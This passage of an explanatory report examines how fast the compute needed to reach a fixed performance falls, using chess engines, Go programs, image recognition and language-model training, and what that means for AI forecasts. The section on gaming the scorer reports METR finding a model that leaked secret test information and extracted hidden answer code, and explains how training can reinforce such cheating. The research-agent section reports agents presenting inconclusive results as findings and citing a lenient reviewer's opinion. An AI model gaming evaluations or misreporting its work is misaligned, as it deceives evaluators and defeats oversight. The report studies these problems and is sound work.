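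Hippke later graphed the comparison Christiano had originally suggested, using Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer world championship. Stockfish 8 could have won that championship with about 50 times less compute than Fritz used, while modern hardware would have made Fritz's compute well over 1,000 times cheaper. Hardware had therefore improved much more than software at the 1995 level of play. Software improved more when measured at a modern level of play, because Fritz can't realistically reach that level with any amount of compute.

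Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, then ran old programs on modern machines. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. When Stockfish 13 was given less compute instead, it matched Stockfish 3 with about 1/27 as much, though that result rests on only ten games. The two figures are close, so adaptation to hardware seems to have mattered little over those eight years, when good desktop processors became only about eight times faster.

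The result is quite different for Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s. When Rebel ran at modern speed, Stockfish 13 matched it with 1/800 of the compute. When both programs examined 17.5 million positions per move, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which put it about 940 Elo behind. Hippke estimated that modern hardware, with about 200 times the compute of a 1994 computer, had raised Rebel's rating by only 274 Elo.

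Nobody has given Rebel enough compute to catch up. If it kept gaining 274 Elo for every 200-fold increase in compute, it would need about 70 million times as much. Its gains per doubling would almost certainly shrink, so the true figure should be higher, and Rebel might never catch up, however much compute it had. The next table converts each saving into a halving time.

| Comparison | Strength held fixed at | Compute saved by newer software | Halving time |
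|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz and Stockfish 8 | Fritz in 1995 | 50-fold over 21 years | 45 months |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | Rebel on a modern machine | 800-fold over 25 years | 31 months |
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | Stockfish 3 | 27-fold over 8 years | 20 months |
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | Stockfish 13 | 32-fold over 8 years | 19 months |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | Stockfish 13 on a modern machine (extrapolated) | 70 million-fold over 25 years | 11 months |

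The two Rebel rows use the same pair of programs and the same 25 years, but their halving times differ almost threefold. If budgets grow 3.6-fold a year, the forecasting formula predicts that the million-fold gap in the earlier examples will close in 9.4 years at the slowest rate in the table and 6.9 years at the fastest. If budgets grow 1.87-fold a year, the predictions are 17 and 10 years.

The Stockfish matches also provide a check on the 15-month halving time obtained by converting Stockfish's ratings into compute. Version 13 is 631 Elo stronger than version 3 in the project's own tests, where versions of Stockfish play each other, but only 379 Elo stronger on a list that includes many other programs. The conversion formula turns 631 Elo into an 80-fold saving and 379 Elo into a 14-fold saving. Hippke's directly measured saving lies between them, which suggests that 15 months is slightly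 too short and 19 or 20 months is closer.

These experiments have several weaknesses. In the comments on *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke acknowledged that he had given Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, almost unheard of on a 1994 computer. He later argued that memory is worth only a few Elo to Stockfish, but Christiano still wanted a test with memory cut to historical levels. Hippke also matched positions per second to calendar years by hand, and estimated the error at a factor of a few for most years before 2020. On the other hand, he ran Stockfish unchanged, and rewriting it for an old processor might have made it a few times faster. He played only short games with Stockfish 3, so he had to assume that the result holds at longer time limits.

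### Why a doubling of compute is worth less to a stronger player

Hippke's repeat of the Stockfish 8 experiment shows where the spread comes from. He halved the number of positions searched per move twelve times and recorded the Elo lost each time. The losses are noisy, so the next table averages them in groups of four. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a year of software work adds 50 Elo at every speed.

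| Positions examined per move | Rating | Elo lost per halving | Halving time at 50 Elo a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million down to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 24 | 6 months |
| 1.1 million down to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 101 | 24 months |
| 68,000 down to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 225 | 54 months |

A 50 Elo improvement in software is equivalent to about two doublings of compute if each doubling adds 24 Elo, but to less than a quarter of a doubling if each adds 225. The same improvement therefore gives halving times that differ about ninefold. The actual difference could be larger or smaller, because a change to a program may not add the same number of Elo points at every speed.

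It isn't clear why the curve flattens. Part of the reason may be that there is a limit to how well anyone can play chess, and two nearly perfect players will mostly draw. Developers may also work hardest on performance at certain speeds. Hippke thought that Stockfish's developers had reasons to care about performance at several million positions per move, because competitions use long games and the developers test each change with short ones, and that nobody tries to make the program good below that range.

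Houdini 3, a rival program from 2013, lost about 420 Elo when cut from roughly 4 million to 260,000 positions per move, compared with about 240 for Stockfish 8. The Elo gained from doubling the positions searched therefore depends on the program as well as the game, even for programs written three years apart. If the curves flatten mostly because of chess itself, the huge savings in scale-up matches are weak evidence about fields with no such ceiling. If they flatten mainly because of how each program searches, other fields could show the same pattern whenever researchers run an old method at a far larger scale than its designers had in mind.

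Neural networks are an extreme case of adaptation. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which learned through self-play, loses strength faster than Stockfish 8 on slow machines. On a 1990s Pentium, Leela would have been rated about 3,000, a level that Stockfish 8 reached with about half the compute. In Go, older programs may be unable to match newer ones with any amount of extra compute. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that KataGo, a neural-network program, plays at the level of a strong amateur on a single processor core even when it examines only one continuation per move, and that the old programs couldn't reach that level on large computing clusters. That comparison leaves out the compute used to train KataGo.

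### How much of the gain came from compute

The share of progress that researchers credit to hardware varies as much as the halving times do. Hippke put it at about 50 percent for a ten-year gap between programs and about 22 percent for a 25-year gap. He concluded that no fixed percentage makes sense, because extra compute adds less and less to an old program's rating. Other researchers have estimated much higher shares.

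Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used historical data instead of matches. They fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 against the logarithm of the number of positions each could examine per second. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo, and computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in ratings. For 104 Go programs since 1990, a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 246 Elo, but computing power explained only 49 percent of the variation.

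Their explanation for the shape of the relationship starts with the way a program looks ahead. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means evaluating a million. In general, a search d moves deep with b continuations at each step needs about bᵈ positions. If every extra level of depth adds s points, then:

Elo = constant + s × d = constant + s × (log C / log b)

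where C is the compute used per move. Rating therefore rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor, so steady progress requires exponentially growing compute. The numbers fit the older evidence well. On the fitted line, the sixfold increase in speed that Levy and Newborn associated with one more level of search adds 188 Elo, close to the 200 that Belle gained per level.

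Thompson and colleagues found that exponentially more compute also gave roughly linear gains outside games, in weather forecasting, predicting the shapes of proteins and choosing where to drill for oil. In weather forecasting, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a reduction of about a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day temperature forecasts. The protein result comes from only five systems. These findings are some evidence that chess is not unusual in how performance improves with compute.

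Their 88 percent does not estimate what faster machines would have achieved with unchanged software, because computing power and software both improved steadily over those sixty years, and a line fitted to computing power alone also picks up software gains that arrived at the same time. They acknowledge this when they credit the gains to computing power and, implicitly, "the algorithm changes needed to harness it." The historical line rises 73 Elo per doubling of computing power, whereas Rebel gained about 36 per doubling when Hippke ran its unchanged code on modern hardware. Judging by that one program, as much as half of the gain attributed to compute could come from software that made use of it.

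Thompson and colleagues defend their claim that compute caused the gains by noting that engineers in these fields ran experiments before paying for bigger machines. They allow that this argument may be weaker for chess after 1997, when developers started spending less on hardware. They also show that the cause matters, because if better software mainly exploits faster machines, its progress should slow when the machines stop improving.

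### The same dependence in image recognition and language models

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied Christiano's distinction to machine learning. They compared two results from an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Modern training techniques cut its error rate by more than half without using more compute, so those techniques help at any scale. A miniature version of the transformer, the design now used in most large AI systems, performed badly with the same amount of compute, so the design's advantages depend on scale.

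Erdil and Besiroglu also showed that the choice of performance level matters. Hernandez and Brown's target was AlexNet's accuracy, about 63 percent of images right. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a formula for accuracy to 124 image-recognition systems and used it to calculate halving times at several levels.

| Share of images classified correctly | Halving time for training compute |
|---|---|
| 60 percent | 7.7 months |
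| 70 percent | 7.5 months |
| 80 percent | 6.7 months |
| 84 percent | 5.4 months |
| 88 percent | 0.7 months |

The rate varies more than tenfold, but nearly all the variation comes from the last row. The halving time falls by less than a third as the target rises from 60 to 84 percent. At 88 percent, slightly above the best systems that used no extra training data, an early method would need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so any later method seems to save an enormous amount. The same effect appeared in the scale-up match with Rebel. The 0.7-month halving time at 88 percent is also the least trustworthy figure in the table, because it depends on extrapolating the formula to old methods at levels they never came near. An easy target therefore gives too slow a rate for frontier systems, though a modestly harder one doesn't change it dramatically.

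In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran language-model experiments similar to Christiano's matches. They trained small transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, and measured how much compute each needed to predict text equally accurately. They also removed newer features from the transformer one by one to measure how much each contributed.

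Most features saved less than half the compute. All the improvements together, including the change from LSTM to transformer, gave a 7.9-fold saving at small scale. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7-fold, which is too high because some of them overlap. Previous researchers had estimated a saving of about 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023, far more than the small experiments could account for.

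The difference could be due to scale. As the models grew, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM widened. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating these trends to the size of training runs in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total reduction in compute of 3,360-fold. They attribute 88 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help mainly at large scale. The change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better way of dividing compute between a larger network and more training data accounts for a factor of 3.7.

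The researchers extrapolated far beyond their largest models, which had only about 29 million parameters, so small errors in the measured trend would change the result a great deal. However, when they varied the trend's steepness by 25 percent either way, the two changes still accounted for most of the saving. They also acknowledge that nobody has put as much effort into tuning large LSTMs as large transformers, so the comparison may understate how well LSTMs can perform. Their total is a factor of 6.5 below the earlier estimate, and better training data and many small improvements might explain the gap.

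They then show how a rate of progress can appear where there is none. In their example, a developer trains a larger model every year with the same current methods, including mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The compute saving over an ordinary transformer is a constant twofold, so the measured rate of progress is zero. But the saving over an LSTM grows 63 percent a year, a halving time of about 17 months, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale.

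Scale-dependent gains are also harder to find, because a change that helps only large models looks useless in a small experiment. This weakens Eth and Davidson's argument that AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips could learn most of what they need from small tests. The problem is smaller in chess, because Stockfish searches several million positions per move even in the short games its developers use for testing.

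### What a forecaster has to fix before borrowing a rate

A halving time is meaningful only for a given reference method, level of performance and range of compute. A forecaster who uses one therefore has to check that all three match those used to define the forecast's compute requirement.

Cotra's requirement assumes the methods of 2020, so it corresponds to a scale-up match, which measures how much compute an old method would need to reach a much higher level. Suppose somebody in 1996 had tried to forecast when a chess program would play as well as Stockfish 13 does on a modern machine. By the extrapolation above, Rebel would have needed about 14 billion times the compute it had. Compute for chess grew 200-fold over the next 25 years. With that growth and the scale-up halving time of 11 months, the formula gives the correct answer of 25 years, but this is guaranteed because all the figures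 come from the same record. With the 31-month halving time from the scale-down match, it gives 49 years.

A very large compute requirement belongs with a fast halving time, and pairing it with a slow one puts the forecast date too late. Conversely, a forecaster who estimates a modest requirement from today's best methods, then applies the rate at which transformers have pulled ahead of LSTMs, will get a date that is too early unless some future design pulls ahead of transformers in the same way. Past rates measured against an old method include the gain from the change of design that replaced it. Forecasters generally model the possibility of another such change separately, as a paradigm shift.

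The forecast also has to allow for software progress slowing when compute growth slows, since the formula treats the two as independent. Suppose the compute requirement halves every 16 months only because affordable compute is growing 3.6-fold a year, and the two rates rise and fall in proportion. If budget growth then dropped to 1.87-fold a year, the halving time would lengthen to 33 months, and a million-fold gap would take almost 16 years to close, compared with 12 if the halving time stayed at 16 months. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on chips or energy could have this effect. The chess evidence is consistent with it, since the newest programs gain most on the fastest machines, but nobody has observed a long period in which computers stopped improving and chess research continued.

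Finally, the forecaster has to decide which compute to count. All of Hippke's matches measure play-time compute. Other computers helped prepare Stockfish 13's neural network, and matches with that engine count some of their work as software progress, so the Fritz comparison used Stockfish 8 instead. The image and language results measure training compute, which is closer to what the formula needs, though they cover a much narrower range of strength and scale than the sixty years of chess.

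## Whether methods and training signals from games carry over to open-ended work

The rate of progress in games is a useful guide to other work only if what produced it also exists there. Some of the progress came from methods, such as better ways to search or to train a network. It also depended on training signals, which tell a program whether it succeeded. Researchers have tried to use both to improve language models, with much more success on tasks whose results a program can check than on tasks that require judgement.

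### Which of KataGo's savings were specific to Go

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) tried to cut the compute a Go program needs to learn through self-play. He compared his program, KataGo, with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. ELF trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or roughly 74 GPU-years. KataGo trained on about 27 GPUs of the same model for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, and ended up stronger. Estimating compute from the size of the networks and the number of positions they evaluated also gives a saving of about 50-fold.

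That is more than five halvings, but the comparison doesn't give a halving time, because both papers date from 2019 and ELF's developers were reproducing AlphaZero's method, not trying to reduce the compute it needed. It does suggest that the method still had a lot of room for improvement, since one developer achieved this reduction with fewer than 30 processors. This fits Christiano's explanation that Go programs improved so fast because there had been very little investment in them.

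Wu also tested how much each technique contributed to the saving. He removed them one at a time, trained each reduced version for about two days, and estimated how much longer it would have needed to reach the full program's strength.

| Technique | Wu's classification | Saving in training time |
|---|---|---|
| Searching deeply on some moves and quickly on the rest | General | 1.37-fold |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then dropping the bad ones from the training data | General | 1.25-fold |
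| Giving each part of the network a summary of the whole board | General | 1.60-fold |
| Predicting the opponent's next move as well as one's own | General | 1.30-fold |
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | Go-specific | 1.65-fold |
| Extra inputs and shortcuts based on the rules of Go | Go-specific | 1.55-fold |

The general techniques together cut compute about 3.6-fold and the Go-specific ones about 2.6-fold, or 9.1-fold overall. Wu thought this was probably an underestimate, because several techniques were still becoming more valuable when the short runs ended. Nobody has assigned the remaining factor of more than five to either category, though Wu attributed some of it to engineering.

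Wu called a technique "general" if it might help in other games or in other systems that learn by trial and error. Two of the four general techniques only make sense for a program that searches while it trains. One of them, varying the depth of search, helps because each game produces many moves to learn from but only one result. Learning to predict the winner requires many games, even hastily played ones, while learning to choose moves requires careful searches. KataGo initially searched 600 continuations on a quarter of its moves and 100 on the others, so the same compute produced more than twice as many games as searching 600 on every move would have.

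Without those two techniques, the general saving falls to about 2.1-fold. Some of that saving came from a method that moved into Go from image recognition, where researchers had already published a similar way of summarising a whole picture.

The techniques that Wu classed as specific to Go are partly general. A Go program that loses because it misjudged one corner of the board normally learns only that it lost. If it also predicts who will own each point, it learns which corner it misjudged. Wu suggested more broadly that a system will learn faster by predicting the parts of a result as well as the whole. This should apply to many tasks, provided there is a way to determine how each part turned out, as there is under the rules of Go.

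Many chess techniques are more specialised. Null-move pruning lets a program abandon a line of play if its position would still be very good after giving the opponent an extra turn. It works because having the move is nearly always an advantage in chess. Endgame tables list the result under perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left, computed by working backwards from checkmate. Neither technique has any obvious use in planning an experiment.

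### Tree search on language models

AlphaZero's central method is to train a network to imitate the results of its own search. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried this on language models while developing R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the attempt failed.

The researchers prompted the model to divide its answers into marked steps, so that each step could serve as a move in a game. A second network, called a value model, guided the search by estimating how promising each partial answer was. They then trained both networks on the answers the search found and repeated the process.

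One difficulty was the number of possible continuations. Looking two moves ahead in chess means considering about 1,200 continuations. A language model picks each token, or fragment of a word, from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, so looking two tokens ahead means considering about ten billion. The researchers limited how many continuations the search could try at each step, but it could then get stuck on poor answers. The value model was also hard to train. AlphaGo had depended on one that kept improving, and the researchers couldn't reproduce that with text.

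They concluded that search could improve a finished model's answers, but that using it to repeatedly improve the model itself remained a significant challenge. They added that their failures didn't show that such approaches can't work. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes a later design that again puts tree search inside training, on tasks with checkable answers. Its search compares unfinished solutions from across the tree when deciding what to extend, instead of always starting again from the question.

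DeepSeek also tried something close to Wu's idea of learning from the parts of a result, by training a network to score each step of a solution. Steps were hard to define, it was hard to judge whether an unfinished argument was going well, and a model could learn to exploit the scoring network's mistakes. No rule settles whether a step in a proof was a good idea the way the rules of Go settle who owns a point at the end of the game.

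DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on whether its final answers were right, and R1 learned to search differently from AlphaZero, by checking its work, going back and trying alternatives in its own text. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens for simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. So the general idea of using more compute on difficult decisions worked for language models, although AlphaZero's algorithm didn't.

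### How language models learn from checkable tasks

The training signal was easier to reproduce than the search. R1-Zero, an early version of R1, started from a language model that DeepSeek had already trained to predict text, then learned almost entirely from a signal like the result of a game.

At each training step, the model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and wrote 16 answers to each. A program scored the answers. For mathematics, it compared the final answer with a reference answer, and for programming, it ran the code on a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for using the required format. It could use any method to reach the answer.

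The training procedure compared the 16 answers to each question with one another:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It then adjusted the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four of the 16 answers are right and each earns a reward of 1, ignoring the reward for format, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so the model learns more from a rare success. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, just as a chess program learns little from playing an opponent it always beats.

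R1-Zero's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers. That is far fewer attempts than the 44 million games in AlphaZero's chess training, but AlphaZero started with only the rules, while R1-Zero started from a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. When the researchers tried the same training on much smaller language models, their AIME scores consistently failed to improve. The training signal seems to have worked only because a great deal of compute had already gone into learning from text.

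This training has a clear signal of success, like a win in a game, and for code it has something like a simulator, but how much these help depends on how fast they run. Software engineering tasks can have automatic tests, but the tests take so long to run that DeepSeek did little large-scale training on them. R1 solved 49 percent of the tasks in a standard software benchmark, compared with 42 percent for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3. On the AIME, a math exam, R1 scored 80 percent and V3 scored 39 percent. So even when a program can check the result, slow checking can remove much of the advantage that games have.

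Somebody also has to produce the tasks, whereas the rules of chess supply an endless number of positions. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on AI systems that operate ordinary computer programs through the screen, lists what each training task requires: a fixed starting state, an example of the finished state, and a checking program that returns 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Passing that test isn't enough, because a checker can recognise the example while misjudging other ways of carrying out the instruction. Writing such tasks by hand is expensive, so the developers automated it, with a separate stage for finding and repairing bad checkers.

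### Self-play on tasks that a model invents

R1-Zero trained without an opponent, on questions that people had chosen in advance. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaced those questions with a form of self-play in which one language model both invents programming problems and solves them.

Each problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from examples. The computer runs every proposed program to make sure that it works and gives the same output twice, and then uses it to check the model's solutions. If the model solves a problem on a fraction p of its attempts, it earns a reward for having proposed that problem:

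reward for proposing = 1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1

The reward is highest for problems that the model can solve only occasionally, while impossible and easy problems earn nothing. The reward therefore favors problems matched to the model's ability, much as an evenly matched opponent provides a suitable level of difficulty in chess.

Zhao and colleagues began with one example program, which returns its input unchanged. They trained two versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, one of them specialised in code. Although all the training problems were about code, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 10.9 points for the ordinary version and 15.2 for the code version. Models that other researchers trained on human-written programming problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

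That comparison overstates the advantage of self-play. Most of the models trained on human problems started from a version that already scored 37 on the mathematics benchmarks, so they had less room to improve than one that started at 27.5. Two of them started from the same code version that Zhao and colleagues used, and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Self-play still gained three to four times as much from that starting point, but it reached only 39, while the best models trained directly on mathematics reached about 46.

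So self-play works outside board games, and skills learned through it transfer from code to mathematics. But both subjects have checkable answers, and the starting models had already been trained on human text. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) proposes a version closer to AlphaZero, in which both networks start from random weights. One writes programs for a very simple theoretical computer, and the other learns to predict their output. The aim is to test whether anything learned this way helps with natural data such as human text.

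### Do the gains spread to tasks that a program cannot check?

DeepSeek's results suggest that methods and training signals from games don't carry over very far to open-ended work. In the AlpacaEval test, a language model judges responses to ordinary requests, and the score is the share of comparisons that a system wins. R1-Zero scored 24.7 percent, compared with 70.0 percent for V3. But V3 had also learned from examples of good responses that R1-Zero never saw, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the training signal.

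The stages of R1's development allow a fairer comparison. One stage, which consisted almost entirely of training on checkable tasks, raised the AIME score from 59 to 74 percent but the AlpacaEval score only from 50 to 56 percent. The score on Arena-Hard, a test similar to AlpacaEval, fell from 77 to 73 percent. The larger gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard came later, when DeepSeek added examples of good writing and a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two responses is better.

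Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained copies of a small, four-billion-parameter language model with the same procedure and number of prompts (5,000), varying only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a program or model that checked the final answer, or from a reward model that scored the whole response. The table gives percentages for four of their nine benchmarks.

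| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics prompts, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checkable mathematics improved conversation by 25.6 points on AlpacaEval and 37.7 on Arena-Hard. Those gains were 45 and 71 percent of what training on conversation achieved. Training on conversation produced nearly all of the gains in mathematics and code, even though the model never saw a reference answer. Adding more checkable tasks probably doesn't close the gap in conversation. A model of the same size, trained by other researchers on 46 times as many prompts with checkable answers, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, almost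 the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

Small models, at least, can improve at checkable tasks without a training signal like the result of a chess game, and such a signal isn't enough for doing well at open-ended tasks. Most of the mathematics gains were in place after only 1,000 prompts, so training may have brought out abilities the model had already acquired from text. Answer checking still helped slightly more on the hardest competition problems, with a score of 14.3 percent compared with 11.7 percent for chat prompts and a reward model.

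The experiment also tests a fairly modest form of open-ended work. Its conversation tests use single responses scored by a language model. The reward model used in training and the judge might share biases, such as one toward long, neatly formatted answers. Yin and colleagues checked for that particular bias, and the model trained on conversation still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after they adjusted for length and formatting.

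Other researchers have tried to make more tasks checkable. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions so a program can mark the answers. This keeps the training signal reliable but tests whether a model recognises a good response, which is easier than writing one. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) criticises several earlier attempts because their experiments used only answers of around ten words.

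### When a model can game the scorer

AlphaZero could only affect the result of a chess game by choosing legal moves. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks using a computer, often works on or near the machine that scores its work, so it may find ways to change its score without doing the task.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem while measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

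| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement of the model's abilities. Cheating is just as serious a problem when measuring a halving time, which requires holding performance fixed. If two versions of a system reach the same score but one cheats more, the difference in their compute does not measure algorithmic progress.

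METR found the cheating during a test, but the same behaviour would do more damage during training. In the earlier example of 16 answers with four successes, suppose two of the successes are honest and two exploit a flaw in the scorer. All four have an advantage of 1.7, so training reinforces the cheating as strongly as the honest work. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because its researchers had seen models learn to exploit them. They did use one for general requests, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training with it made the problem worse. They called it an open challenge to train at scale on tasks such as writing, which lack a reliable scorer.

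A system trained with a perfect scorer may still not learn the whole task. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacking KataGo with opponents designed to exploit its weaknesses. By then, the latest KataGo networks had used more than 15,000 processor-days of training, about 30 times as much as Wu's original run. Self-play had prepared KataGo for opponents that played like itself, and systems trained on problems less clearly defined than Go would probably have more such weaknesses.

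### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work with nothing like a win signal. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credit and access to graphics processors to answer each question and write its own paper. The original authors, who knew the questions well, then reviewed the agents' papers.

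The agents did all the engineering, including debugging their computing environments, running hundreds of experiments and compiling finished papers. Nine of the eleven AI researchers and policy experts who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' initial ideas were similar to those of the original authors, who nonetheless gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped promising ideas after tests too small to be conclusive, and presented the negative results as findings. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

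By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues list projects in which agents beat expert researchers at improving a fixed score, such as the training speed of a small language model. One would expect this pattern if progress depended on a signal like those in games. But it doesn't prove that the signal is the cause, because choosing a research direction may be harder than the engineering that follows.

The study is small. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. However, the agents' own reviewer, another copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later did. The agents mostly responded to its criticisms by adding caveats.

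A reviewer like this might eventually provide the missing training signal. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable automatic judge of research could drive rapid progress through trial-and-error training. They couldn't tell whether theirs was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. One of the outside AI review tools recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that opinion in their final reports. Training agents on such a tool's judgments would reward papers that appeal to a lenient reviewer.

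How much this matters to a forecast depends on how much AI research is open-ended. If most progress comes from improving well-defined scores, agents could speed it up a great deal without being able to choose good questions. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know the proportion, and two papers couldn't establish it.

### Performance is not the same as compute

Nearly all of this evidence concerns how well systems perform, not how much compute they need to reach a fixed level of performance. Systems could score higher on checkable tasks than on open-ended ones because they started out better at them, not because they improved faster, so the gap in scores can't confirm Cotra's view that benchmark progress only partly carries over.

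The experiment by Yin and colleagues allows a rough calculation about compute. Training each small model took 2.6 to 3.4 hours on eight graphics processors, or about 21 to 27 processor-hours, while the earlier model, trained on 46 times as many prompts, took about 1,500. The model trained on mathematics with checked answers roughly matched the earlier model in both mathematics and conversation, so the compute needed fell by a factor of about 55 to 70 on both kinds of task. Faster processors could account for part of that drop, and the earlier model remained better on some benchmarks. The calculation also leaves out the far larger amount of compute used to teach both models to predict text.

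The compute saving also depends on the target level of performance. It can't be calculated for a score of 61 on AlpacaEval, because the earlier method never reached that score. The same problem arose with old chess programs and modern levels of play. It is likely to be common in open-ended tasks, since a better source of reward can raise performance to a level that the previous signal may not reach with any amount of compute.

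DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters directly on checkable tasks, and it scored 47 percent on the AIME. A similar model trained instead to imitate 800,000 examples generated with R1 scored 72.6 percent. The researchers called imitation economical, but the saving is partly an illusion because imitation relies on the compute that had already gone into R1, much as Stockfish's network relied on the compute that had gone into Leela Chess Zero.

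Forecasts based on compute assume that a system will succeed once it has enough, but compute doesn't seem to have limited the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested. Neither agent spent half of its credit for using the model, and a 24-hour extension didn't rescue either paper. However, this was compute for running a model, and more compute in training might have produced an agent with better judgement.

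A direct test would apply the training methods of several successive years to a checkable task and an open-ended one, and record the compute each method needed to reach the same standard. The open-ended task would need a judge whose standards stayed constant and which the systems couldn't learn to exploit. Human experts could fill that role, but Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because each review took days of an expert's time. If researchers built an automatic judge good enough to replace the experts, developers could also train systems against it, which would give the task much the same kind of training signal as a game.

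## Rates in other fields, and how the biological anchors forecast fared

When Cotra published her forecast in 2020, nobody had measured how fast the compute needed to train language models was falling, so she took her rate from other fields. Several groups have since measured it, so forecasters can now check whether any of the older rates, including those from games, would have predicted it.

### Halving times outside games

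Linear programming and mixed integer programming have some of the longest records outside games. Hernandez and Brown reported a halving time of 13 months for mixed integer programs between 1996 and 2017, which Cotra cited. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) summarises two comparisons. Between 1988 and 1995, successive versions of one leading program became more than 1,000 times faster at linear programs, a halving time of about eight months. From about 2001 to 2020, better algorithms made solvers only nine times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed integer programs, which gives halving times of six years and 40 months.

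The early rate for linear programming would therefore have been a poor guide even to later progress in linear programming. Some of the spread probably comes from the choice of test problems. The biggest advance after 2001 was on problems that older programs couldn't solve in a reasonable time. In one benchmark, 62 percent of the problems went from taking more than 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds. An average speed-up is likely to miss much of this, because a run that doesn't finish has no running time to compare.

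Researchers measured progress in SAT solving with an experiment much like Hippke's chess matches. They ran 2019 solvers on 1999 computers, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 computers. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so the compute needed had halved about as often as computer speed doubled, roughly every two years.

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, surveyed more than 100 families of algorithms, each consisting of the known ways to solve one problem. Many families had stagnated, while others had improved enormously. For problems with a million items, between 30 and 43 percent of the families had improved faster than hardware. The survey covers a broad list of standard problems, so it should be less biased toward fast-moving fields than most.

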